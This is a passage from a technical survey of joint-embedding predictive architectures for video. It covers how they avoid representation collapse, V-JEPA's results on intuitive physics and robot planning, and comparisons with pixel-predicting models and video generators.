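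LeCun's main argument is that a generative model must account for every detail of its target, while a JEPA's encoder can discard unpredictable details. The representation can also become more abstract as the prediction horizon grows. A driver can't say exactly where the car will be at every moment of an hour's journey, but can say which town it will reach. LeCun therefore proposed stacking JEPAs, so that higher levels predict further ahead from coarser representations.

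LeCun listed four aims for training. Both representations should carry as much information as possible about their inputs, the target representation should be easy to predict, and any random latent variable that helps the prediction should carry as little information as possible. Training for easy prediction without also preserving information leads to collapse. To keep the representations informative, LeCun proposed adding penalties, while other researchers have used negative examples, decoders or changes to the training procedure.

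### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss replaces "predict the next representation" with "pick it out from a list". Contrastive predictive coding, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, summarises the past as $c_t$ and gives each candidate representation $z_j$ a score, $z_j^\top W_k c_t$, where $W_k$ is a learned matrix for horizon $k$. One of the $N$ candidates is the true future and the others, the negatives, come from elsewhere in the data. The loss is

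$$L = -\log_2 \frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^\top W_k c_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_j^\top W_k c_t)}$$

With eight candidates, a collapsed encoder gives them all the same score, so each gets a probability of 1/8 and the loss is 3 bits, the same as for random guessing. A network that gives the true future a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. If the average loss over N candidates is L bits, the summary carries at least $\log_2 N - L$ bits of information about the future, or 2.85 bits in this case. With eight candidates, this estimate can never exceed 3 bits, however much information the summary carries.

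Van den Oord and colleagues trained such a network on 100 hours of speech. A linear classifier on its representation identified the phone 64.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for standard audio features and 74.6% for a network trained with labels. Accuracy was only 28.5%, about the same as for random weights, when the network predicted up to 2 steps of 10 milliseconds ahead, and it peaked at 12 steps.

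The negatives determine what the network has to represent. If they all come from other videos, the network can pick out the true frame by its background and ignore the ball. If they come from the same video, the background doesn't help, but neither does anything else that stays constant, such as an object's identity.

### A decoder as an anchor

Another safeguard is to add a decoder and train the encoder to reconstruct its input as well:

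$$L = \lVert p(f(x_{\le t})) - f(x_{t+k})\rVert^2 + \lVert g(f(x_t)) - x_t\rVert^2$$

A collapsed encoder makes the first term zero, but the second term is then at least the variance of the input. However, the second term also puts the raw input back in the loss, which again pushes the encoder to represent the flickering lamp.

Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, use this anchor in a model of the cortex, whose layers anatomists number from the surface inwards. Sensory signals reach layers 4 and 5 at about the same time, but take longer to reach layer 2/3, which receives them through layer 4. Nejad and colleagues propose that layer 2/3 uses this delayed input, together with signals from higher areas, to predict the activity of layer 5. In their model, layer 5 also learns to reconstruct its own input.

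Nejad and colleagues trained the model on striped patches that turned 18 degrees one way or the other, or stayed still, depending on a context signal. A linear decoder identified the upcoming patch from layer 2/3 with 93% accuracy. Without the delay through layer 4, layer 2/3 received the current input and no longer learned to predict the next one, much as a video model fails to learn when its target leaks into its input. When they removed the reconstruction loss, layers 2/3 and 5 converged to similar outputs whatever the input. They note that maximising the variance also guards against this. Their patches and handwritten digits contain little irrelevant detail, so the experiments don't show what drawbacks the decoder would have on natural video.

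### Stopped gradients and slow targets

Bootstrap Your Own Latent, or BYOL (Grill and colleagues, 2020), has no negatives and no decoder. It trains on two altered copies of a photograph. The "online" network encodes one copy and predicts the representation that a "target" network gives the other. Gradient descent changes only the online network, and the target network's weights $\xi$ slowly follow the online weights $\theta$:

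$$\xi \leftarrow \tau \xi + (1 - \tau)\theta$$

At the start of training $\tau$ is 0.996, so the target moves 0.4% of the way at each step. A constant output would still give a loss of zero, but in practice the network did not learn to produce one. A linear classifier on its representation identified 74.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

Chen and He (2020) simplified this in SimSiam, where one encoder handles both copies. They kept the stopped gradient, so training treats the target as fixed even though the same encoder produced it. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Without the stopped gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

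An example with one weight shows what the stopped gradient does. Let the input $x_t$ be a single number with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 between successive values. The encoder multiplies it by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. The loss is

$$L = E(p w x_t - w x_{t+1})^2 = w^2 (p^2 - 1.9p + 1)$$

The best predictor is $p = 0.95$ whatever the value of $w$, and it gives a loss of $0.0975\,w^2$.

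Ordinary gradient descent on $w$ lowers this loss by shrinking $w$. The gradient is $0.195\,w$, so with a step size of 0.1 each step multiplies $w$ by 0.9805. After 100 steps, a weight that started at 1 has fallen to 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.0975 to 0.0019. The prediction hasn't improved, since the error is still 9.75% of the representation's variance.

If we stop the gradient, the target $w x_{t+1}$ counts as fixed, and the gradient becomes

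$$2pw\,(p - 0.95)$$

With the best predictor this is zero, so $w$ does not change. If $p$ is below 0.95, $w$ grows, and if $p$ is above 0.95, $w$ shrinks towards collapse. The stopped gradient therefore prevents collapse only while the predictor is good enough.

In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and colleagues (2023) analyse linear networks in which the gradient is stopped and the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder. They prove that training preserves the lengths of the encoder's columns and the angles between them, so dimensions that start out independent cannot merge. In an idealised setting, training also moves the encoder towards the features that best describe how one state leads to the next. Both results depend on the predictor learning faster than the encoder.

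Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) showed, in a linear model of BYOL and SimSiam, that the encoder's weights decay to zero if either the predictor or the stopped gradient is removed. They also found that training tends to align the predictor with the main directions of the representation. When they set the predictor directly from those directions, accuracy on ImageNet was 2.5 points higher than with a trained linear predictor.

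De Melo Costa and colleagues ask when a representation near zero will grow. In their linear model, each component of the data has a force that makes it grow and another that makes it shrink, and it escapes collapse if the ratio of the two exceeds 1. For a predictor that multiplies everything by $p$, and a component whose successive values have a correlation of $r$, their ratio reduces to

$$\mu = \frac{r}{p}$$

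With $p = 0.9$, a signal with a correlation of 0.95 grows, while a signal with a correlation of 0.5 and random noise both fade. The process that can destroy the representation also removes unpredictable detail from it. If only a few components have a ratio above 1, the resulting representation has only a few dimensions, which is partial collapse.

The speed at which the target network follows the encoder doesn't change the ratio, so it affects how fast a component grows but not whether it grows. With $p = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.95, the equations give a growth rate of about 0.16 when the target follows quickly and 0.008 when it follows a hundred times more slowly.

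They also prove that the predictor barely changes while the representation is near zero. In the one-weight example, the predictor's gradient is $2w^2(p - 0.95)$, which is 10,000 times smaller at $w = 0.01$ than at $w = 1$. A network that starts with a tiny representation and too large a predictor weight can therefore collapse before training corrects that weight. Experiments on more than 800 variants of a small model trained on tables of data supported the predicted boundary, although the theory describes only the start of training.

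### Recurrent predictive learning

Friedemann Zenke's group has built a model of the cortex on the same mechanism. Gorgan Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, call it recurrent predictive learning. An encoder without memory turns each frame into $z_t$. A recurrent network, the integrator, combines these over time into $c_t$, and a predictor $f$ uses $c_t$ to predict a later output of the encoder. The loss is

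$$\lVert f(c_t) - \text{sg}(z_{t+\Delta})\rVert^2$$

where sg marks the stopped gradient and $\Delta$ is the horizon.

The network was trained on videos of cartoon animals that moved, turned and changed size. Linear probes on $c_t$ recovered which animal was present and its position, velocity and orientation. When the same network was instead trained to keep its output similar from one moment to the next, with penalties against collapse, the probes recovered the animal, but its velocity and orientation were poorly represented. In recorded speech, this second version identified the speaker but not the phones, which change too quickly for this objective to preserve.

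Another version predicted the integrator's own later activity, $c_{t+\Delta}$, and did worse, especially on noisy videos. Gorgan Mohammadi and colleagues explain that a recurrent network can generate a predictable series unrelated to its input. For example, the integrator could count the frames. Its activity would then vary and its loss would be zero, although it contained no information about the animal. Predicting the output of an encoder without memory prevents this, since such an encoder can't count frames.

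The journal eLife published the preprint with three reviews. One reviewer wrote that the paper did not explain in detail how the model avoids collapse, and that the animals' movements were very predictable. In natural scenes, where movement is uncertain, such models tend to represent what is present and ignore how it moves. Another reviewer suspected the tasks might be easy enough for any model.

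In reply, the researchers credited the stopped gradient, a higher learning rate for the predictor and the choice of the encoder's output as the target. They also normalised the encoder's activity so that the representation did not start out nearly collapsed. This agrees with the one-weight example. They accepted that their results need testing on harder data. On video of real mice, a probe for movement reached an $R^2$ of only 0.08, but a network trained with labels reached only 0.19, probably because the mice mostly sat still. For speech, a horizon of eight steps produced useful representations but a horizon of one step did not, which matches van den Oord and colleagues' earlier finding.

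### Penalties on variance and covariance

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun's VICReg (2021) puts the constraints of slow feature analysis into the loss as penalties, which it calculates over a batch of examples:

$$\sum_j \max\big(0,\; 1 - \text{sd}(z_j)\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(z_i, z_j)^2$$

The first sum penalises any unit whose standard deviation is below 1, so a collapsed encoder with 32 units gets a penalty of 32. The second penalises units that vary together.

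Suppose two units output (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for four frames. Each unit has a standard deviation of 1, so the first penalty is 0, but the units are copies of each other and their covariance is 1. If they instead output (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), their covariance is 0 and so is the covariance penalty.

However, units can be uncorrelated and still depend on the same quantity. Let $z$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two units be $z$ and $(z^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so they pass both tests, although the second unit adds no information to the first.

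### Constraining the whole distribution

In LeJEPA, Balestriero and LeCun constrain the whole distribution of the representation rather than only its variances and covariances. They push it towards an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction and no dependence between dimensions. The outputs of the two units above do not have this distribution because they lie on a curve.

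Balestriero and LeCun chose the isotropic Gaussian by asking which distribution is best for a later task that nobody knows in advance. Suppose two representations each have two directions and a total variance of 2, split evenly in one and into 1.9 and 0.1 in the other. When we fit a linear probe to noisy labels, the uncertainty in its weights is proportional to the sum of the inverse variances, which is 2 for the even representation and about 10.5 for the uneven one. The difference matters less when new data resemble the labelled data, because the badly estimated weight then applies to a direction in which the representation hardly varies. They also prove that, for a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises one kind of error in classifiers that compare an example with its neighbours.

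Checking a distribution in hundreds of dimensions directly is impractical, so at each step the method picks random directions, projects the batch of representations onto each of them and tests whether the resulting numbers $h$ look normally distributed. If every possible projection is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the whole distribution must be the isotropic Gaussian.

The test compares the average of $e^{ith}$ over the batch with its value for the normal distribution, $e^{-t^2/2}$, at several values of $t$. For projections symmetric around zero, the average of $e^{ith}$ is the average of $\cos(th)$.

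| Projections in the batch | Average at $t=1$ | Average at $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| All zero (collapse) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | 0.54 | −0.42 |

The last row has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it would pass a variance penalty, but it fails this test. LeJEPA needs no stopped gradient or slow target, and it has one weight to tune. A linear classifier on one large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. Balestriero and LeCun report that the training loss predicts this accuracy well, so engineers can choose between models without labels.

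The constraint assumes that a Gaussian representation suits the world. Klindt and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, the angles explained 95% of the variance in the learned representation. When the data came from a controller that moved the arm towards goals, the angles never explained more than 50%. Goal-directed movement breaks several of the theory's assumptions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution.

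They also compared three safeguards on artificial data with up to 4,096 latent variables. At 2,048, the Gaussian constraint and the VICReg penalties both recovered the variables with an $R^2$ above 0.999, while a contrastive loss reached 0.73. At 4,096, all three failed with a batch of 256 examples, but the Gaussian constraint worked again with a batch of 1,024. Its guarantee therefore depends on having enough examples to estimate the distribution.

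### Learning from pixels without a pretrained encoder

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used the Gaussian constraint to train a JEPA directly from video of simulated worlds. The encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, and the predictor uses them and the agent's action to predict the next frame's 192. The loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times the Gaussian penalty. Maes and colleagues write that the prediction error alone leads to collapse. The whole model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

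To choose actions, a planner encodes a picture of the goal, tries 300 random sequences of actions in the model and keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal's representation. It then samples new sequences similar to those and repeats. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, this method reached the goal in 96% of trials. PLDM, an earlier JEPA that builds on VICReg and has seven loss terms, reached it in 78%. DINO-WM, which avoids collapse by predicting the features of a frozen, pretrained image network, reached it in 92%.

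Maes and colleagues also changed one part of the model at a time:

| Change to LeWorldModel | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| Reconstruction loss added | 86.0% |
| Smaller predictor | 80.7% |
| Larger predictor | 86.7% |
| No dropout in the predictor | 78.0% |
| Dropout of 50% instead of 10% | 66.7% |

Leaving out dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered success by as much as the gap between LeWorldModel and PLDM, so we can't attribute that gap to the Gaussian constraint alone. The reconstruction loss made planning worse, probably because the encoder had to keep visual details that don't help with control. Success stayed above 80% for penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.2 and dropped sharply at 0.5, where the penalty outweighed the prediction error. These experiments varied the penalty's weight but never removed the penalty.

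LeWorldModel did worse than both competing models in the simplest world, where a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that an encoder cannot easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian when the world has only about two latent variables. But a linear probe recovered the dot's position as well from LeWorldModel's representation as from PLDM's, so the representation contained the necessary information and the poor planning had another cause.

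Another test checked whether the model had learned physics by measuring its prediction error on impossible events. The error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when it changed colour. This is some evidence of abstraction, since colour has no effect on how these objects move.

During training, successive representations of a video also came to lie along increasingly straight lines, although no term in the loss encouraged this. Maes and colleagues call the straightening a form of "temporal collapse" and suggest that it arises because the Gaussian penalty applies to each time step separately and leaves the path through time unconstrained. It probably helped in this case, because a straight path is easy to predict.

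### A representation of the wrong thing

All of these safeguards can succeed while the encoder ignores the ball. Suppose each clip of the ball video has different wallpaper that stays the same throughout the clip. An encoder could output 32 independent features of the wallpaper. Over a batch of clips, these features each have a variance of 1, are uncorrelated, and may even be Gaussian. They are also perfectly predictable, so the latent-prediction loss is zero.

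*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* tested whether JEPAs could locate a moving dot against background noise. JEPAs with contrastive or VICReg losses did at least as well as a model trained to predict pixels when the noise changed at every step, but they failed when it stayed fixed. Increasing the variance penalty wouldn't help, because a representation of the fixed noise already satisfies it.

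One possible change is to calculate the variance across the frames of a single clip, where the wallpaper is constant. A reviewer of recurrent predictive learning pointed out that if the variance comes only from different moments, nothing pushes the network to represent which object is present, and if it comes only from different objects, the network can ignore what changes over time. The researchers replied that their comparison model used both kinds of variance.

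*AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that a model can satisfy safeguards based on variance, rank or covariance and still lose information about causal dynamics. Some recent methods therefore add an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to predict the agent's action from two successive representations. The encoder then has to represent whatever the action changed, since an unchanging background such as wallpaper gives no clue to the action. This requires a record of the actions, which most video lacks. The loss also ensures only that the encoder represents what the agent can move, so a driving model could satisfy it by representing its own car and ignoring the pedestrians.

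## Evidence from large video models

Most comparisons so far used small networks and simple videos. Since 2024, researchers at Meta have trained the V-JEPA family of latent-prediction models on up to a million hours of natural video, and others have trained large models to output pixels or discrete codes. These models show what networks learn from prediction when data and capacity are plentiful.

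V-JEPA is trained to fill gaps in a video clip rather than to predict what comes next. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts up to three seconds. A mask hides large blocks, covering about 15% or 70% of the picture, at the same place in every frame, so the network cannot fill a hidden patch by copying it from the previous frame. The encoder receives the visible patches, and the predictor estimates the representations that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gives to the hidden ones. Training stops gradients at this copy to prevent collapse. Because the hidden patches come from the same moments as the visible ones, V-JEPA's results support future prediction only if a network learns similar things from filling gaps and from predicting the future.

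### Impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants two scenes that differ only in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure which scene the infants look at longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas et al., 2025) adapted this test to V-JEPA. The encoder receives the first frames of a video, and the predictor outputs representations of the frames that follow. "Surprise" is the distance between these predictions and the encoder's representations of the actual frames. The video in each pair with the greater average surprise is classified as the impossible one, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

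V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a small set of simulated videos matched pixel by pixel. It scored 66% on GRASP, a larger simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues had not trained it on any of these datasets. They also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts the pixel values of hidden patches, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These three models did only marginally better than networks with random weights.

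Five copies of a smaller V-JEPA were trained on tutorial videos and compared with 20 untrained networks to see which physical properties the model had learned. The table shows the accuracy in percent for the properties on which V-JEPA was significantly better.

| Property | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects don't jump between places | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
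| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Objects don't change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Objects don't vanish | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on colour, on solid objects passing through each other, or on collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low to capture precise interactions and that such interactions are rare in the training videos. On InfLevel-lab, the tests of gravity and solidity depend on an earlier clip showing, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it could not have passed these tests.

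The effect behind the 98% is small. On IntPhys, an impossible event raised the average surprise by about 0.008, on a total of about 0.57, or 1.4%. The test works because the two videos are otherwise identical. Judging a single video is harder, since a cluttered but possible scene can produce more surprise than a simple impossible one. On a private test set, the largest V-JEPA ranked a possible video as more surprising than an impossible one 19% of the time for vanishing objects, and people made the corresponding error 24% of the time. The next smaller V-JEPA had an error rate of 40%, not far from chance.

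The comparison with VideoMAEv2 does not isolate the effect of the training target, because the two models learned from different videos. The measure may also be unfair to pixel prediction. Suppose the white ball covers 12 pixels, rolls behind a screen and must come out at one of four separate, equally likely places. The best pixel prediction is a ball of brightness 0.25 in each. If the ball comes out, the loss is $12 \times 0.75^2 + 36 \times 0.25^2 = 9$. If it never comes out, the loss is $48 \times 0.25^2 = 3$. Measured surprise would then be three times as high for the possible event as for the impossible one, even if the network represented the ball well. Latent prediction can avoid this if the encoder represents the presence of a ball separately from its position.

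The language models had a different task, which was to identify in words the video that broke the laws of physics. Qwen2-VL gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, so its failure was not just due to how it phrased the answer. Garrido and colleagues write that their results do not show that pixel predictors or language models cannot learn intuitive physics.

A V-JEPA with only 115 million weights still scored over 85% on IntPhys. V-JEPA performed best when trained on tutorial videos and almost at chance when trained on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. The amount of video can't explain this, because Something-Something contains 168 hours, and a sample of only 128 hours of tutorials still gave over 70% on every property. The tutorials are longer and more varied, and one of these differences probably matters.

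Later tests were less favourable. On IntPhys 2 (2025), a benchmark with more complex scenes, most models performed at chance level, while people were nearly perfect. Garrido and colleagues had suggested training on video that resembles what infants see. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tested this by training V-JEPA on recordings from cameras worn by three young children, and found no significant improvement on IntPhys 2. The recordings were a tiny fraction of the usual amount of training data, so it is unclear whether the result was due to the kind of video or the amount.

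### Recognising and anticipating actions

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2, an encoder with a billion weights, on 22 million videos and images. They then froze the encoder and trained an attentive probe, a small four-layer transformer, on its output to classify actions. On Something-Something, where labels such as "throwing something" depend on the movement, not the object, V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% accuracy. InternVideo2, a video model trained largely by matching video with text, reached 69.7%.

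Such a probe is much more powerful than a linear one and can combine information across patches and frames, so a high score shows that the representation contains information about motion, though that information may be hard to extract. Assran and colleagues warn that the encoders were trained on different data, so the table compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. Their own training data also gave their model an advantage on these tests, because it included the training videos of Something-Something and YouTube scenes that an automatic filter chose for their similarity to four of the collections.

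Greater scale raised average accuracy across six tests modestly, from 84.2% to 88.2%. Training on eleven times as many videos and images added 1.0 point, an encoder more than three times as large added 1.5, longer training added 0.8, and longer and sharper clips added the rest.

Epic-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, tests prediction more directly. The model receives a clip that ends one second before an action begins, and a probe has five guesses to name the action. The probe also receives the predictor's representation of the frame one second ahead. Averaged over the action classes, the guesses from V-JEPA 2 included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, an eight-billion-weight model built for this task. Accuracy fell at longer horizons, and the test covers only kitchens and a fixed list of actions.

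*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) reports individual features inside a frozen V-JEPA encoder that correspond to changes in the state of objects in first-person video. The sparse autoencoder used to find these features is itself trained by reconstruction, but it reconstructs the encoder's activity instead of pixels.

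### Copying returns in representation space

V-JEPA 2 did badly when the task depended on exactly where things are. A linear probe scored 22.2 on ADE20K, a standard test that requires labeling every part of a photograph, where the best image models score over 50. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss was the cause. The loss covered only the hidden patches, so nothing trained the encoder to describe each visible patch in its own place. They added a second loss on the visible patches and varied its weight.

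| Weight of the loss on visible patches | Labelling parts of a photograph | Recognising actions (Something-Something, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 72.8 |
| 0.05 | 26.4 | 71.0 |
| 0.2 | 29.6 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 53.8 |
| 1.0 | 24.6 | 51.1 |

Copying likely caused the drop in the last column, as Mur-Labadia and colleagues suggest. For a visible patch, the predictor receives the encoder's output and must predict what a slowly updated copy of the encoder outputs for the same patch, so passing the input through nearly solves the task. This is the identity solution again, in representation space. It is distinct from collapse because the representations still differ from patch to patch.

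A moderate amount of this reconstruction was still useful, because it made the encoder keep local detail. Mur-Labadia and colleagues kept the gain by giving more weight to visible patches near hidden ones and applying both losses at several depths of the encoder. Accuracy on actions then recovered to 72.1%, and the labelling score rose to 38.6. Among their largest models, V-JEPA 2.1 beat V-JEPA 2 by a wide margin on labelling and depth, but at equal size it did slightly worse on actions (76.9% against 77.3%) and anticipation (38.4% against 39.7%). Kosova and Croce's small predictive encoder had the same weakness, since it encoded less of the walker's physical state than an autoencoder did.

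### Planning with a robot arm

Planning tests whether a model can predict the future. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame's representation, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next frame's representation. Because the encoder is frozen, its representations can't collapse during this training. Much like LeWorldModel, the system plans by searching for the movement whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, and it plans again after each movement.

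The model controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It succeeded in 65% of trials at picking up a cup and 80% at moving one to a new place. Octo, a robot controller that imitates recorded demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials on each task, although its training data included over a million recordings.

In one laboratory, they also compared it with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, which they adapted to the same robot data.

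| Model | Time per movement | Reach a position | Pick up a cup | Move a cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2 with the new predictor | 16 seconds | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The search tested 800 candidate movements per round with V-JEPA 2 but only 80 with Cosmos, because generating video is slow. The table therefore shows that planning in representation space is more practical, but not that the generator's representation contains less information. Nobody had reported planning with Cosmos before, so better settings may exist.

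The system also had help. To move an object, it received pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. The researchers chose the camera position by hand after trying several, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm's axes point. The system predicted only one step ahead because errors accumulate over longer predictions.

Mur-Labadia and colleagues repeated the cup tasks with V-JEPA 2.1. Grasping success rose from 60% to 70% with the same planning, and to 80% with eight steps of planning, which had made V-JEPA 2 perform worse. Each gain is one extra success in ten trials.

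### Pixels and codes as targets

VideoMAE hides most of the patches of a clip and trains a small decoder to output their pixels. With frozen weights, VideoMAEv2 reached 56.1% on Something-Something, 82.8% on Kinetics-400 (everyday activities, many of them recognisable from one frame) and 71.4% on ImageNet. A V-JEPA 2 model of about the same size, which predicts latent representations instead of pixels, reached 75.3%, 86.6% and 84.6% on the same benchmarks. These results are evidence for latent prediction, but the VideoMAEv2 figures come from other researchers, who used different probes and data.

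*An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2025) treated video like text. A fixed tokenizer turned each frame into 256 codes from a vocabulary of about 8,000, and a transformer called Toto learned to predict each code from those before it, training on about a trillion codes. Predicting discrete codes, like predicting words, avoids the blurring that squared error causes.

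The largest Toto, with 1.1 billion weights, reached 75.3% on ImageNet. On Kinetics-400 it reached 74.4%, compared with 79.8% for a much smaller VideoMAE and 84.4% for DINOv2, an image model from Meta trained without labels. Toto's input pictures were smaller, at 128 pixels across, which probably lowered its accuracy. However, the researchers continued to train Toto on its prediction task while they fitted the probe, which gave it an advantage.

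Toto's order of prediction is another likely reason for its modest scores. It predicts each frame row by row, so it can use neighbouring patches from the same frame for every code except the first. Yao and colleagues found this order much less effective than predicting whole frames. Toto still learned something about objects over time. In a test of locating a ball hidden by other objects, a version of Toto fine-tuned for the task was right 62.8% of the time with 16 frames, against 55.2% for a network designed for the task.

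For all three sizes of Toto, recognition was best when probed at about half the model's depth. It fell towards the output, where the layers have to produce the next code, so a probe on the last layer alone would underrate the model. In a supplement, Rajasegaran and colleagues report that a tokenizer with another kind of code raised a small Toto's score for tracking objects from 20.4 to 29.9, so the original codes had probably discarded detail that tracking needs.

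Toto improves with scale more slowly than language models do. Its loss falls as $C^{-0.0378}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, compared with $C^{-0.048}$ for GPT-3. Doubling the computation therefore cuts the loss by 2.6% for Toto and 3.3% for GPT-3. Rajasegaran and colleagues attribute the difference to the redundancy of successive frames and to cruder tokenizers.

More recent methods combine ideas from pixel and latent prediction. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) keeps Toto's patch order but doesn't use its vocabulary. Instead, a language model learns to predict the next patch's representation, with a stopped gradient on the target. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train an encoder to predict pixels, then freeze it and use its representations as the targets for a second network. The frozen targets can't collapse because training never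 changes them. The second network did better than V-JEPA 2 when tested with frozen weights, and also for the same amount of computation, even when the first encoder was small and weak. In *LayerLock*, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) move the target gradually from shallow layers to deep ones and report better features for both pixel and latent predictors. These results suggest that pixel prediction brings useful information into a network and that latent prediction mainly makes it easier to use. Scardecchia and Yang's comparison of autoencoders suggested the same.

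### What video generators learn

Video generators are the largest models trained to produce pixels or compressed pixels, so they are the best test of whether enough capacity can make up for having to predict irrelevant detail. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and treated the resulting video as the answer. Without training for these tasks, Veo 3 could outline objects, find edges, edit images, simulate the use of tools and solve mazes. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes similar results in medical imaging, where generators outlined anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later phases of a scan. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) argues that these models can also learn a task from examples in their input.

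To outline an object it has not seen in this form, a generator needs some internal description of where objects begin and end. That is good evidence that it learned useful features, but weaker evidence that they can be learned from unlabelled video alone, because Veo 3 also learned from text. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the whole system as a black box, including a language model that rewrites the instruction before the generator receives it, so part of a solution may come from the language model. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes a related problem with tests of physics. If the prompt describes an apple falling, the generator can show it falling without having learned anything about gravity.

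In *How far is video generation from world model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models on simulations of simple shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics, so the researchers knew the exact law and the range of the training data. The models were almost perfect within that range, and they improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. They failed on speeds and sizes outside the range, even with more data and larger models.

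In these failures, the models imitated the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. Similarity depended first on colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. A rule such as "add the velocity to the position" would work at any speed, but the models behaved more like the lookup table that Recanatesi and colleagues called the combinatorial solution, with smooth blending between entries. They could predict familiar data accurately without learning the rule.

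Tests on real footage gave similar results. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several generators, including Sora and VideoPoet, could continue recordings of physical events. Their physical understanding was severely limited, and the generators whose videos looked most realistic were not the ones that got the physics right.

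Three of that study's five researchers, Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, also worked on the Veo 3 study eight months later, which reached a much more hopeful conclusion. The two conclusions are compatible because Veo 3 was a newer generator and most of its tasks concern what is in a picture rather than how a system evolves. Kang's experiment is also a limited guide to large generators, since its models learned only from a narrow simulated world. A model trained on millions of hours of varied video has far fewer situations outside its range, which makes failures rarer but isn't evidence that it has learned a law.

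### Does the target have to lie in the future?

A network that fills gaps can use the frames on both sides. Suppose the ball's position changes by a random step with variance 1 in each frame. Predicting the next position from the past leaves an average squared error of 1, but filling in one missing position between two known ones leaves only 0.5, so the target contains less unpredictable noise. But if the ball moves steadily from 10 to 16 over two frames, a network can find the missing 13 by averaging, while a network that has to continue the sequence 10, 13 needs to work out the velocity. It is unclear from these examples alone which task teaches more.

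Garrido and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained one version of V-JEPA with its usual blocks hidden, one with the last four of the 16 frames hidden as well, and one with a random 90% of all patches hidden. Every version had to predict the future in the physics test. Hiding the last frames made the scores slightly worse, even though it made training more like the test. Random hiding lowered scores by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification. The models learned enough from filling gaps to predict a second or two ahead. But no version was trained only to predict the future, because the one that hid the last frames also hid blocks in the earlier frames, which left it less visible video to predict from.

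Models that predict the next frame also need masks. Li, Jin and colleagues had to hide parts of the past frames. Without this masking, their model could predict the next frame mostly by copying the previous one, so it learned poorly and its accuracy collapsed.

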